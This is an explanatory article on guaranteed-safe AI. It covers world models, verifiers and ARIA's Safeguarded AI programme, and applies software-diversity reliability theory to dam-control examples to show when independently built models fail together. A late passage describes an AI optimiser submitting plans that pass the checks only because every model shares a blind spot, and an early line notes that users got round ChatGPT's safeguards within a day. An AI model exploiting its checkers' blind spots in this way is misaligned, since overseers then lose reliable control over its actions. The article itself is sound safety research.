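# Forcing diversity in world models through distinct formalisms, data and abstraction levels

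## What a world model is and why several might be built

A world model is an explicit mathematical description that predicts what follows from an action or a plan. Weather services, epidemiologists and dam operators all use such models, which they usually call simulations or forecasting models. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a neural network's internal representation of its surroundings, which is different because nobody wrote it down and it is hard to read.

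Explicit world models matter to AI safety because some researchers propose letting a powerful AI act only after its plans have been checked against one. If the model is wrong, a dangerous plan can pass the check. A possible remedy is to have several people, teams or AI systems each build a model of the same thing, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. The people in charge can try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the builders use different mathematical languages, data or levels of detail, or by giving them different information.

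### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It argues that testers who find no dangerous behaviour may have missed it. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. For systems that could do great harm, the paper calls for quantitative safety guarantees like those engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear plants.

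Their architecture has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects people will accept, for instance that the chance of a flood in the next three days stays below one in a million. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular plan from it, meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof, but it can also be a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the true bound with more computing time.

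A verifier needs a world model because safety is mostly about outcomes. Without one, the verifier can only establish facts about an AI's inputs and outputs, such as that the AI never orders a floodgate to open beyond its range. It can't establish whether the town downstream will flood, because that depends on the river.

Nobody has to trust the AI that made the plan or the AI that found the proof, because the proof can be checked. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. There is no similarly easy way to check the world model. They rank ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1. Level 3 is a probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over such models, that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires formal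 verification that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. They concede that for anything involving human behaviour or the economy, engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and machine learning has to help build it.

### A correct proof about the wrong dam

Suppose an AI runs a dam and proposes water releases ahead of a storm. (Dalrymple and colleagues name dams among the infrastructure they would like to secure.) The reservoir can take another 6 million cubic metres before water runs over the top, and the forecast is for 10 million to flow in over the next day. The AI proposes opening two gates, each of which passes 2.5 million cubic metres a day.

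The world model is a water balance, which is bookkeeping for a reservoir:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + I_t - R_t$$

Storage at the next step equals current storage plus inflow minus release. Over the day, storage rises by 10 − 5 = 5 million cubic metres. The reservoir has room for 6 million more, so the verifier proves that it will not overflow. Then one gate jams shut and the release drops to 2.5 million. Inflow now exceeds release by 7.5 million, so 1.5 million cubic metres spill over the top.

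Every step of that proof was correct, but it assumed that the dam's gates always open, and the real dam's gates do not. Something similar has happened with software. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

They propose that a model should include its own uncertainty. In a simple version, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a plan runs for n steps. A proof that the plan is safe in the model then supports a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it is safe in reality. With ε at one in a thousand and 72 hourly steps, that is about 93 per cent, which is too low for a dam. The formula shows how quickly small doubts add up, but somebody has to supply ε, and a builder who never thought about jammed gates will not have accounted for them in ε.

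Building caution into a single model helps more. Guaranteed safe AI, by definition, requires a model that, where feasible, errs on the side of including too many possible outcomes. A builder can leave open whether each gate opens or jams and require the proof to hold in both cases, which would have ruled out the plan above. But this only works for problems the builder has thought of, and if the builder allows for everything, no plan is safe in the resulting model.

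Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They also argue that every other safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, though less explicit ones. The second reply seems right. The first is weaker than it looks, because an AI could understand the world very well while the model that people wrote down, audited and gave to the verifier is still missing a gate.

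So anyone relying on a proof must still trust whoever wrote the model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme on these lines, calls the models a "root of trust" and insists that teams of humans audit them. In the document's May 2026 revision, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who succeeded him as the programme's director, expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up.

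Formal verification used to take experts years of work, but proof search is scaling up fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In many projects, the hard part will no longer be the proof but the description of the world, which faster proof search does not make more accurate. Auditors can read that description line by line and still miss something it leaves out, such as a gate. A second model built by someone else gives them something to compare it with.

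### What the proposal offers on using several models

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI so that the guarantee can rest on a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution over them. They mostly discuss the distribution, in which a learning system assigns a probability P(T | D) to each theory T that might explain the data D. The verifier can then weigh a plan against many theories at once, which guards against overconfidence when the data fit several explanations. This still falls short of having separate builders, because one procedure generates all the theories from one body of data. If the data are misleading, or if no theory includes a jammed gate, every theory in the distribution has the same fault.

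The paper comes closer at level 2 of its scale, where people test a machine-learned distribution by checking whether it assigns enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. This compares two builders with different methods, even if the purpose is to grade one of them.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds the Safeguarded AI programme, whose documents lean towards a single shared model. Dalrymple's original plan was a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would model the task, search for proofs and let an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. AI systems would help experts write the model and would discuss its components with humans, or potentially with each other, much as programmers review one another's code. Such discussion catches mistakes but also spreads the participants' false beliefs, so someone who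 wanted independent opinions might forbid it.

The programme draws on many mathematical languages. Dalrymple listed differential equations, Markov processes (systems that jump at random between states), Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving through a process) and several more. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a team in Tallinn on Petri nets, one in Bristol on event structures and one in York on stochastic modelling. But the theory work is meant to produce one common foundation in which people can express and combine all these languages, and Ammann's thesis contains no plan for rival models of the same system. The foundation could still help with rival models by making them easier to compare, but it would also add another possible source of shared error.

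### Where the programme stands in late 2026

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024, has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to demonstrate an AI controller with quantitative safety guarantees in a physical setting such as electricity-grid balancing, but its aims have shifted a good deal. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI systems for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the needed abilities to arrive by default. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the programme's software tools.

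Dalrymple then handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and stayed on as technical adviser. At the end of April, ARIA (2026) described the handover as recent. The revised thesis, which followed in May, puts cybersecurity first and gives up on a timely international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects totalling £22 million. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems, but the first round of those projects will run to completion, and Ammann still lists water operations as a possible later use.

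World models are still needed after the turn to software, because a proof that a program is secure depends on assumptions about what an attacker can do and how the hardware behaves. The November decision also affects anyone who hopes to use AI systems as separate builders, because if general-purpose commercial models do the modelling, two teams that never communicate may well be using the same one.

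### Two builders, one dam

The dam example is simple enough to show what several models could add, and it illustrates some terms, mostly from reliability engineering.

A *builder* is the person, team or AI system that produces one of the parallel models. A *demand* is one case that the models have to evaluate. Here, each demand combines a situation, such as tonight's water level and tomorrow's storm, with a proposed plan, such as two open gates. A *false clearance* occurs when a model classifies an unsafe plan as safe. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, wastes water or electricity but does not cause anyone to drown.

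A system with several models needs a rule for combining their outputs. Under the *either-may-veto rule*, the system blocks a plan if any model classifies it as unsafe. Reliability engineers call this a 1-out-of-N system, because one working model out of N is enough to stop the accident. The rule causes more false alarms, but a dangerous plan gets through only if every model classifies it as safe, which is a joint false clearance.

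The size of the gain depends on whether the models fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues give an optimistic calculation for redundant components in general. If each of two components fails at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. Under that assumption, two dam models that each falsely clear one demand in a hundred would both falsely clear the same demand one time in ten thousand. If they fail on exactly the same demands, the joint rate is one in a hundred and the second model adds no protection. Developing the models separately does not by itself make their failures independent.

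In the storm example, suppose a second builder writes a *discrete-event model*, which steps from one event to the next (a gate opens, a motor fails, a repair crew arrives), whereas the water balance tracks only quantities of water. This builder has to list what each gate can do, and jamming is an obvious entry. The model shows that one jammed gate leads to an overflow, which rules out the plan that the water balance had cleared.

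On another night, both builders take their inflow from the same river gauge, which indicates 8 million cubic metres. In the water balance, storage rises by 3 million. In the discrete-event model, which leaves out two jams on one day as too rare, it rises by at most 5.5 million. The plan passes in both models. But the river has burst its banks upstream, part of the flood has bypassed the gauge, and 11.5 million cubic metres arrive. Storage would have to rise by 6.5 million even with both gates working perfectly, so the dam overflows. The difference in *formalism*, the mathematical language of the model, did not help because both models used the same wrong inflow figure. A builder who estimated the inflow from radar measurements of rainfall might have vetoed the plan, though radar has errors of its own.

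The builders can also differ in *abstraction level*, meaning how much detail a model keeps. One might work with hourly totals of water while the other computes the detailed hydraulics of the reservoir and its spillway. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a more abstract model can make the specification easier to express and the proof easier to find, but may be less accurate. For example, an hourly total hides a surge that lasts ten minutes. The hydraulic model could catch the surge, but its builder has many more parameters to get wrong.

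Finally, the builders can differ in what they know. Suppose the operator wrote in a maintenance memo that the gates never jam. If both builders read it, both may leave jams out of their models, whatever mathematics they use. Withholding the memo from one builder makes that builder think about the gates from scratch, but also withholds anything in the memo that was true.

Builders who work apart and make their own choices on all these points have *unforced diversity*. Their models may turn out quite different, or they may both use the water balance and the river gauge because everybody learns those. *Forced diversity* means that somebody requires the difference, for example by making one builder use the equations and the other the events, or by giving one the gauge and the other the radar. A builder forced to use an unfamiliar or unsuitable method may produce a worse model, so forcing is worthwhile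 only if the models then fail on different nights. The question is which of these differences, in formalism, data, abstraction or information, makes joint false clearance rarer, and by how much.

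## Why separately built models fail together, and what different methods change

Software engineers faced the same question when they began letting programs fly aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. Some had several teams write the same program without talking to one another, hoping that the programs would then fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recall in *Modelling software design diversity* that early practitioners used "independently" informally, mostly to mean that the teams did not communicate, and assumed that the failures would therefore be statistically independent. Two results in probability theory from the 1980s, which apply equally well to models of a dam, show why this doesn't follow and what happens when the teams use different methods.

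### Two builders, one method

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, starts from a population of programmers. For the dam, this is everyone the operator might have hired to model it with water-balance equations, each of whom would have produced a model. One demand x might be a particular storm together with a plan to open two gates, which would flood the town. Some of the models would wrongly clear the plan, and the rest would block it. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the fraction that would fail on x. It is also the probability that a model fails on x if the operator picks its builder at random from this population.

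Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a toy population of four possible programs, which a team would produce with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. On one demand, only the second and third programs fail, so that demand's difficulty, θ, is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A different development method would change the four probabilities, so θ depends on the method as well as the demand.

A finished model either always fails on a given demand x or never does. We don't know which model a builder will produce or which demand will arise, and Eckhardt and Lee deal with these two uncertainties one at a time.

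Start with a single builder, and write Q(x) for the probability that demand x arises. The chance that a randomly chosen model fails on a randomly chosen demand is the average difficulty:

$$E[\theta] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)$$

Suppose two builders use the same method and have no contact. For a fixed demand x, each has a chance θ(x) of producing a model that fails on it. Neither builder's choices affect the other's, so the failures on x are independent, and both models fail with probability θ(x)². Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, gives a strict test of "no contact": an observer inside one team should be unable to find out whether the other team exists. Teams that share test cases would not pass. Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of diversity might regard even this much independence as an unattainable ideal.

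Finally, let the demand vary too, and average θ(x)² over everything that might arise:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Multiplying the two failure rates gives E[θ]², which leaves out Var(θ). A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if practically every demand has the same difficulty. Otherwise, two isolated builders using the same method will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This holds even if every demand is easy, unless they are all equally easy. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who assumes independent failures is implicitly assuming equal difficulty.

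Suppose that 90 per cent of the demands on the dam models involve ordinary inflow, 5 per cent an extreme storm and 5 per cent a gate fault. Among models that use equations, none fails on ordinary inflow, a tenth fail on a storm, and half fail on a gate fault because their builders never thought of a jammed gate. One such model fails with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.03. Two of them fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.013. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would give 0.03² = 0.0009, which is too low by a factor of 14.

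The reason is easiest to see from the point of view of an operator who finds out that the first model has failed. Before that, the chance of a gate fault tonight was 5 per cent. But gate faults account for 0.025 of the model's 0.03 failure probability, so the chance is now 83 per cent. The second builder has never met the first, but that builder's model now has to deal with what is probably a gate fault, and half of all equation models fail on those. Its chance of failing has gone from 3 per cent to 43 per cent. In general,

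$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

Nothing passed between the builders. Their models fail together because both get the same night, and some nights are harder than others.

Small differences in difficulty between demands can greatly increase the number of programs needed to meet a strict reliability target. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, almost 99 per cent of demands cause no program to fail, and no demand causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A single program fails on about two demands in ten thousand. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion demands, five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed when difficulty varies this way.

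### Two builders, two methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function. Their model was meant for projects where managers force teams to use different programming languages or testing regimes, for example, as Airbus did for the A320's flight-control software.

The derivation goes through as before. On a fixed demand, a builder using method A fails with probability θ_A(x) and an isolated builder using method B with probability θ_B(x), so both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

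$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. If A and B are the same method, it equals the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result again. If they differ, it can be smaller than the variance, or even negative.

Now suppose the second builder of the dam model uses the discrete-event formalism. Only a tenth of builders who use it miss a gate fault, but they model water movement crudely, and half of their models fail on an extreme storm.

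| Situation | Probability | One equation model fails | One discrete-event model fails | Two equation models both fail | Mixed pair both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inflow | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme storm | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gate fault | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average over all demands | | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The two methods are equally good on average, and two discrete-event models would fail together as often as two equation models, with a probability of 0.013. Using one model of each kind lowers that probability to 0.005 through the change of method alone, though this is still more than five times the 0.0009 expected if the failures were independent.

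Salako proves that something like this has to happen whenever two methods do equally well when paired with themselves. The proof starts from the fact that the square of θ_A − θ_B can't be negative. Multiplying out that square and rearranging gives

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2\right]$$

The left side is the joint failure probability of the mixed pair. The first term on the right is the average for the two unmixed pairs, here 0.013. The second term, here 0.008, is the gain from mixing, and it comes entirely from demands that are harder for one method than for the other. The gain is zero if users of the two formalisms struggle with the same nights to the same degree, however different the formalisms look.

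This gives an operator a reason to force diversity without knowing any of the numbers. Someone who can't tell which method is better, and would otherwise toss a coin and give it to both builders, will on average do at least as well with one builder on each. (If one method is known to be much better, two models by that method may beat a mixed pair.)

### A blind spot that both methods share

Suppose now that one demand in a hundred involves a landslide into the reservoir, which would push water over the top of the dam however well the gates worked. Nobody who models the dam by either method thinks about the hillside, so the difficulty of this demand is 1 for both methods. The probability of ordinary inflow drops from 0.90 to 0.89 so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

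Each model alone now fails with probability 0.04. Two equation models fail together with probability 0.023, and the mixed pair with probability 0.015. Each figure is 0.01 higher than before. Mixing still lowers the probability of joint failure by 0.008, because the methods do not differ on landslides, but that is now a reduction by a factor of about 1.5, down from 2.6.

Hiring more builders doesn't help with this. The probability that N builders' models all fail on a given demand is the product of N difficulties. As N grows, that product shrinks towards zero for storms and gate faults but stays at 1 for landslides. Landslides account for one demand in a hundred, so no set of equation and discrete-event models, however large, can have a joint failure probability below 0.01. To get lower, the operator needs a builder who might include landslides. If a third method led eight builders in ten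 to include them, adding one model built that way would reduce the landslide contribution from 0.01 to 0.002.

Landslides cause a quarter of a single model's failures but two thirds of the mixed pair's. Diversity removes errors that differ between builders, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that every builder makes. These are the hardest to find by comparing the models, because the models agree.

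Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by summing over mistakes instead of demands. A builder makes mistake i with probability p_i, and a demand that exposes it arises with probability q_i. If different mistakes affect different demands, a single model fails at an average rate of Σp_i q_i, and two models built separately by the same method fail together at an average rate of Σp_i² q_i. The second sum is at most p_max times the first, where p_max is the probability of the most common mistake. If at most one builder in ten makes any given mistake, two models fail together, on average, at most a tenth as often as a single model fails. If every builder makes the same mistake, p_max is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

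This bound is attractive because it needs only one number, but that number is hard to judge. Popov and Strigini warn that an assessor may have seen mostly faults that are easy to detect, while other kinds are more likely to remain in the finished product. The landslide is an extreme example, because an assessor who shares the builders' blind spot would never put it on the list.

Common errors do even more damage under the majority rule. With the either-may-veto rule, an extra model can only reduce false clearances, but in a majority vote, adding models makes a wrong verdict more likely on any demand that more than half of the builders fail. If 60 per cent of builders fail on some demand, the probability of a wrong verdict rises from 0.6 with one model to 0.648 with three, and with enough models it is almost certain. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding voters beyond a certain number can therefore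 make the system less reliable. In one of their examples, the best number is seven.

Forced diversity can also backfire in a majority vote, as Littlewood and colleagues note. Suppose there are three rare situations, each with probability 0.01. Models built with method A always fail in the first and second, those built with B in the second and third, and those built with C in the first and third. Each model alone fails with probability 0.02, and so does a majority vote of three A models. A vote of one A, one B and one C fails with probability 0.03, because two of the three are wrong in each rare situation. Under the either-may-veto rule, the same mixed trio never fails, because one model is always right.

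### Failing together less often than chance

Two models built by different methods never fail together if no demand is difficult for both methods. In the dam example without landslides, suppose that equation models never fail on storms but fail on 60 per cent of gate faults, while discrete-event models never fail on gate faults but fail on 60 per cent of storms. Each method still has an average failure probability of 0.03. On every demand, however, at least one of the two difficulties is zero, so their product is zero and the mixed pair never fails together. The covariance is −0.0009, which cancels the 0.0009 probability of joint failure expected under independence. Two equation models would fail together with probability 0.018, more than before, because their failures are now concentrated on gate faults.

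The covariance is negative if demands that are harder than average for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. Two methods can have opposite strengths and still not meet this condition. In the original example, the equations were five times better at storms than at gate faults, and the discrete-event models were the reverse, yet the covariance was +0.0041. This is because neither method has any trouble on 90 per cent of nights, which brings down the average difficulty. Even equation models fail on 10 per cent of storms, compared with only 3 per cent of demands overall. Storms and gate faults are therefore both harder than average for both methods.

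Suppose each method in this example still has an overall failure rate of 0.03. For the two to fail together less often than independent methods would, each would have to fail on less than about 1.5 per cent of the cases it is good at and more than 58 per cent of the others, a ratio of nearly forty to one. Most pairs of sensible methods probably don't differ that much.

The answer also depends on which cases are counted. If the operator tests the original models only on storms and gate faults, in equal numbers, each method fails on 30 per cent of the tests. Independence then predicts joint failure on 9 per cent, but the mixed pair fails together on only 5 per cent, so the covariance is negative. The models are the same as before, and the result differs only because the tests leave out ordinary nights. A report that two methods fail together no more often than independence predicts therefore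 means little unless it describes the cases tested.

Evidence from real programs is limited. Littlewood and Miller used experimental data to compute the correlation between two difficulty functions in two cases. The correlation was positive for Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negative for another experiment in which the researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived. Finding the negative correlation took 13 programs by one method and 29 by the other, and they see no way to justify assuming one in a real application.

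### From programs to world models

The derivations assume that demands arise with some probability, that each verdict is either right or wrong, and that builders do not influence one another. A world model that clears or blocks plans fits these assumptions. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the same argument for redundant hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

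It also applies when the models take different inputs. *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) considers a safety system in which one program reads pressure and another reads temperature. Both readings come from the same plant during the same emergency, so an emergency that is hard to recognise from one may also be hard to recognise from the other. This is a reason to doubt engineers' earlier argument that such programs might fail independently. For the dam, a river gauge and a rain radar both have to work during the same storm.

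World models probably have more cases with difficulty close to 1 than programs do, and extra builders and different formalisms help least with those cases. Programmers usually work from a specification, and if it is correct, a careful team can in principle get every case right. Builders of a world model have to supply the facts themselves, and some of those facts may not be known to anyone they could have asked.

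The formulas are also hard to use. Estimating θ(x) requires commissioning many models built by the same method and counting how many fail on x. For a one-off dam model there may be only two builders, so the variance and covariance are unknown. AI builders change this to some extent. If an AI system can produce a dam model with little effort, the operator can have it produce two hundred and count the failures. That would give a usable estimate of θ for that system and those instructions, but only on demands for which the operator already knows the right answer, and it would not cover landslides if nobody thought to test for them.

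If one method is better understood than the other, we can still estimate the worst case for how often both fail. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) studies a reactor protection system with fewer than twenty types of demand. One of its two channels contained software. The engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed on each type, but they had only an overall rate for the software. The paper therefore assumes the worst case, in which as many of the software's failures as possible occur on the types where the other channel is weakest. Suppose the dam's operator knows the discrete-event failure rate for each situation but only the overall rate of 0.03 for the equations. In the worst case, all the equation models' failures occur in storms, and the pair fails together with probability 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015,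 half the risk of using the equations alone.

All the dam figures are subject to a warning from Bishop and colleagues that the calculation treats every demand within a type as equally hard, when real storms differ in difficulty. A difficulty of 0.1 might mean that each storm causes a tenth of equation models to fail, or that a tenth of storms cause all of them to fail. In the second case, two equation models fail together on 10 per cent of storms rather than 1 per cent. If gate faults behave the same way, the second equation model adds no protection. The mixed pair's figure of 0.005 could be anything from zero to 0.01, depending on how often both methods fail on the same storms and gate faults.

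The operator could measure joint failures directly, without using θ, but that takes a great many demands. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, or more than twelve years of records at one demand a night. The flood specification in the earlier example, one in a million, would require about 4.6 million nights. Independence is a tempting assumption because it would let the operator test each model to one in a thousand and multiply the two probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

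All these results are also averages over models that builders might have produced, but the operator has two particular models. Depending on luck, the two might have no failures in common or identical ones. Eckhardt and Lee compare a pair with no common failures to getting two heads in two tosses, which doesn't prove that a coin is biased. Under the either-may-veto rule, though, no pair gives false clearances more often than the better of its two models does.

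Popov and Strigini's tenfold improvement, for mistakes with at most a 10 per cent chance of occurring, is an average across possible pairs. An assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure about a particular pair needs an upper limit, and the guaranteed improvement in that limit is only about threefold. This threefold figure assumes that builders make many small mistakes independently of one another. The average is more useful at the start of a project, when the operator must decide which methods to assign before any models exist.

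The probabilities Q(x) describe demands that arise by chance, but the AI chooses the plan in each demand. If it searches through thousands of plans for the one that produces the most electricity and still passes both models, it may well find a plan that passes only because both models are wrong. This can happen without the AI intending it, since plans that ignore a real danger will often look better than plans that allow for it. A joint failure probability of 0.005 on randomly chosen plans could then be much too low for the plans the AI submits.

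## Choosing the methods, and when a weaker one is worth including

An operator who decides to force a difference between two dam models still has to choose which difference. The builders could use different mathematics or different measurements, run their models on different software, or have different people check the results. Engineers call such a choice a *diversity-seeking decision*. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999) addressed this choice in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, subtitled "How to Progress from Intuition to Science". Fifteen years later, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that industry consensus, judgement or "educated intuition" generally drove these decisions.

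### What engineers vary, and on what evidence

The most detailed official guidance comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects reactor owners to guard against a single design error that could disable every channel of a safety system, but it long had no standard for how much diversity was enough. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed one in the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010). They list 25 ways two systems can differ, in seven groups: the basic technology, the manufacturer, the processing hardware, the function performed, the people and companies involved, the signals measured and the program's logic.

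They then recommend three combinations. Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies, as at Sizewell B in England, where an analogue system backs up one that runs on microprocessors. Strategy B pairs two different kinds of digital technology, for example a microprocessor and a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. Strategy C uses two different microprocessors. All three also call for different design companies, different functions and different measured signals.

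Most of this applies to world models. Changing the formalism is roughly like changing the technology or logic, and changing the data is changing the signals. But none of the 25 items concerns how much detail the designers keep or what they are allowed to read.

An appendix turns the list into a score. An item's weight depends on its rank within its group, so in a group of three the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The ranking comes from a 1994 NRC report, and the justification is that nobody had revised it in more than a decade of use. Each group also has a weight based on how often fifteen existing designs and published positions used its items. Signals get 0.87 and manufacturers only 0.25. The assessor adds up the weighted items and divides by the average for the fifteen. A result of 1.0 or more counts as enough diversity. An example reactor protection system scored 0.56 without a backup,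 and a backup system proposed for a US reactor scored 1.24.

This calculation uses no failure data. It assumes that if engineers often use a kind of diversity, it works. Because the pass mark is an average, some of the fifteen designs and positions that define it must fall below it. The score therefore measures whether a design is about as diverse as its peers, not how often two channels will fail together. Such a comparison is useful to a regulator who wants to treat applicants consistently. NRC staff have confirmed that their review guidance refers to the report.

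Better data would not be easy to get. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Design Diversity* that most advice on diversity rests on experience of *faults*, the mistakes left in a program, while safety depends on *failures*, the demands on which those mistakes do harm. For example, giving two dam builders different textbooks might stop them from both getting evaporation slightly wrong, which would never cause a flood, but leave them both unaware that gates can jam. Littlewood and colleagues still think reducing shared faults may be the best approach available when nobody knows which faults matter.

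Using different programming languages is a popular way to diversify software, but *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) found that the choice of language had little to do with how many mistakes the programs shared, even though programmers made fewer mistakes in some languages than in others. Most shared mistakes came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification given to all the teams, which changing the language doesn't fix. Someone choosing what to vary between two world models should likewise first consider where a shared error would probably come from. A second formalism won't help, for example, if both models use data from the same faulty river gauge.

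Using different underlying platforms (hardware and operating systems) may be worthwhile in any case. According to NRC, British researchers considered this generally necessary because designers usually have no other effective defence against platform faults. For world models, the equivalent of the platform might be the simulation software or, if AI systems build the world models, the AI model those systems use.

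The choices of formalism and data source also interact. An operator with two of each can pair an equation-based model that uses gauge data with an event-based model that uses radar data, or swap the data sources. Using programming languages and test methods as their example, Littlewood and colleagues warn that knowing how much the options differ one at a time is not enough to determine which combination is best.

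### When a weaker method earns its place

Salako's proof shows that when an operator has no reason to prefer either of two methods, one model of each is a better choice than two of the same. Often, though, the operator knows that one method is better and must decide whether to use it twice or pair it with a weaker but different one.

Suppose five methods are available. All of them handle ordinary nights perfectly, so only difficult nights matter. Half of these have storms and half have gate faults. The last column shows how often a model built with each method would fail on the same night as a separately built model that uses method A.

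| Method | Fails on storms | Fails on gate faults | Average on difficult nights | Fails together with an A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 25% | 5.5% |
| D | 2% | 58% | 30% | 8.8% |
| E | 58% | 2% | 30% | 3.2% |

Method B is very different from A. It does worst on storms, where A does best, and the covariance between their difficulties is negative on difficult nights, as designers hope. But B is so poor that it also fails on half of all gate faults, where A tends to fail. An A model and a B model fail together on 12 per cent of difficult nights, more than twice as often as two A models.

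Methods D and E are worse on average than A and C, but one handles storms almost perfectly and the other gate faults. One D model and one E model fail together on only 1.2 per cent of difficult nights, compared with 5 per cent for two A models and 5.5 per cent for a pair that combines the two best methods. Littlewood and colleagues describe both possibilities in general terms. A diverse pair can be worse than two models built by the better method, and two inferior methods can together beat the best ones.

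What decides the matter, under the either-may-veto rule, is how the second model does on the nights when the first one fails. Its performance on other nights can't prevent a false clearance, because the first model has already blocked the plan. When one A model fails, a second A model also fails 25 per cent of the time (5 divided by 20). A B model would fail 60 per cent of the time and an E model 16 per cent. So E is a better partner for A than another A model would be, even though E fails half as often again overall. In symbols, a model by some method M should replace the second A model if

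$$\frac{E[\theta_A\theta_M]}{E[\theta_A]} < \frac{E[\theta_A^2]}{E[\theta_A]}$$

If the operator has a collection of cases that models built by method A got wrong, they can therefore test candidates for the second method on those cases, without needing to know each candidate's overall failure rate. The collection will leave out any mistakes in A models that nobody has discovered yet, so a good result is only partial evidence.

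A weak partner may also veto many safe plans, a drawback the table doesn't show. If it does so every week, the staff will be tempted to overrule it even when it is right.

### Choosing without knowing which method is better

Many operators will have no such collection of cases, and may not even know which method is better. Popov and colleagues prove a result for this situation about the chance that a finished pair is good enough, whereas the earlier formulas gave an average failure rate.

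Suppose the operator allows false clearances on at most one demand in a thousand. A model is adequate if it meets this requirement by itself. Under the either-may-veto rule, the pair meets the requirement if at least one model is adequate. If neither is, the pair may still meet it because the models may fail on different demands, but in the worst case they fail on the same ones.

Let q_A be the probability that a builder using method A produces an inadequate model, and q_B the same for method B. Suppose A is the better method, though the operator doesn't know that, and write q_A = k·q_B with k between 0 and 1. A small k means that A is much better. If the operator forces one builder to use each method, and the builders work separately, the worst-case probability of an inadequate pair is

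$$q_{\text{forced}} = q_A\,q_B = k\,q_B^2$$

If the operator leaves the choice to the builders, each picks A with some probability α. One builder then produces an inadequate model with probability αq_A + (1 − α)q_B, and for two builders the worst case is the square of that:

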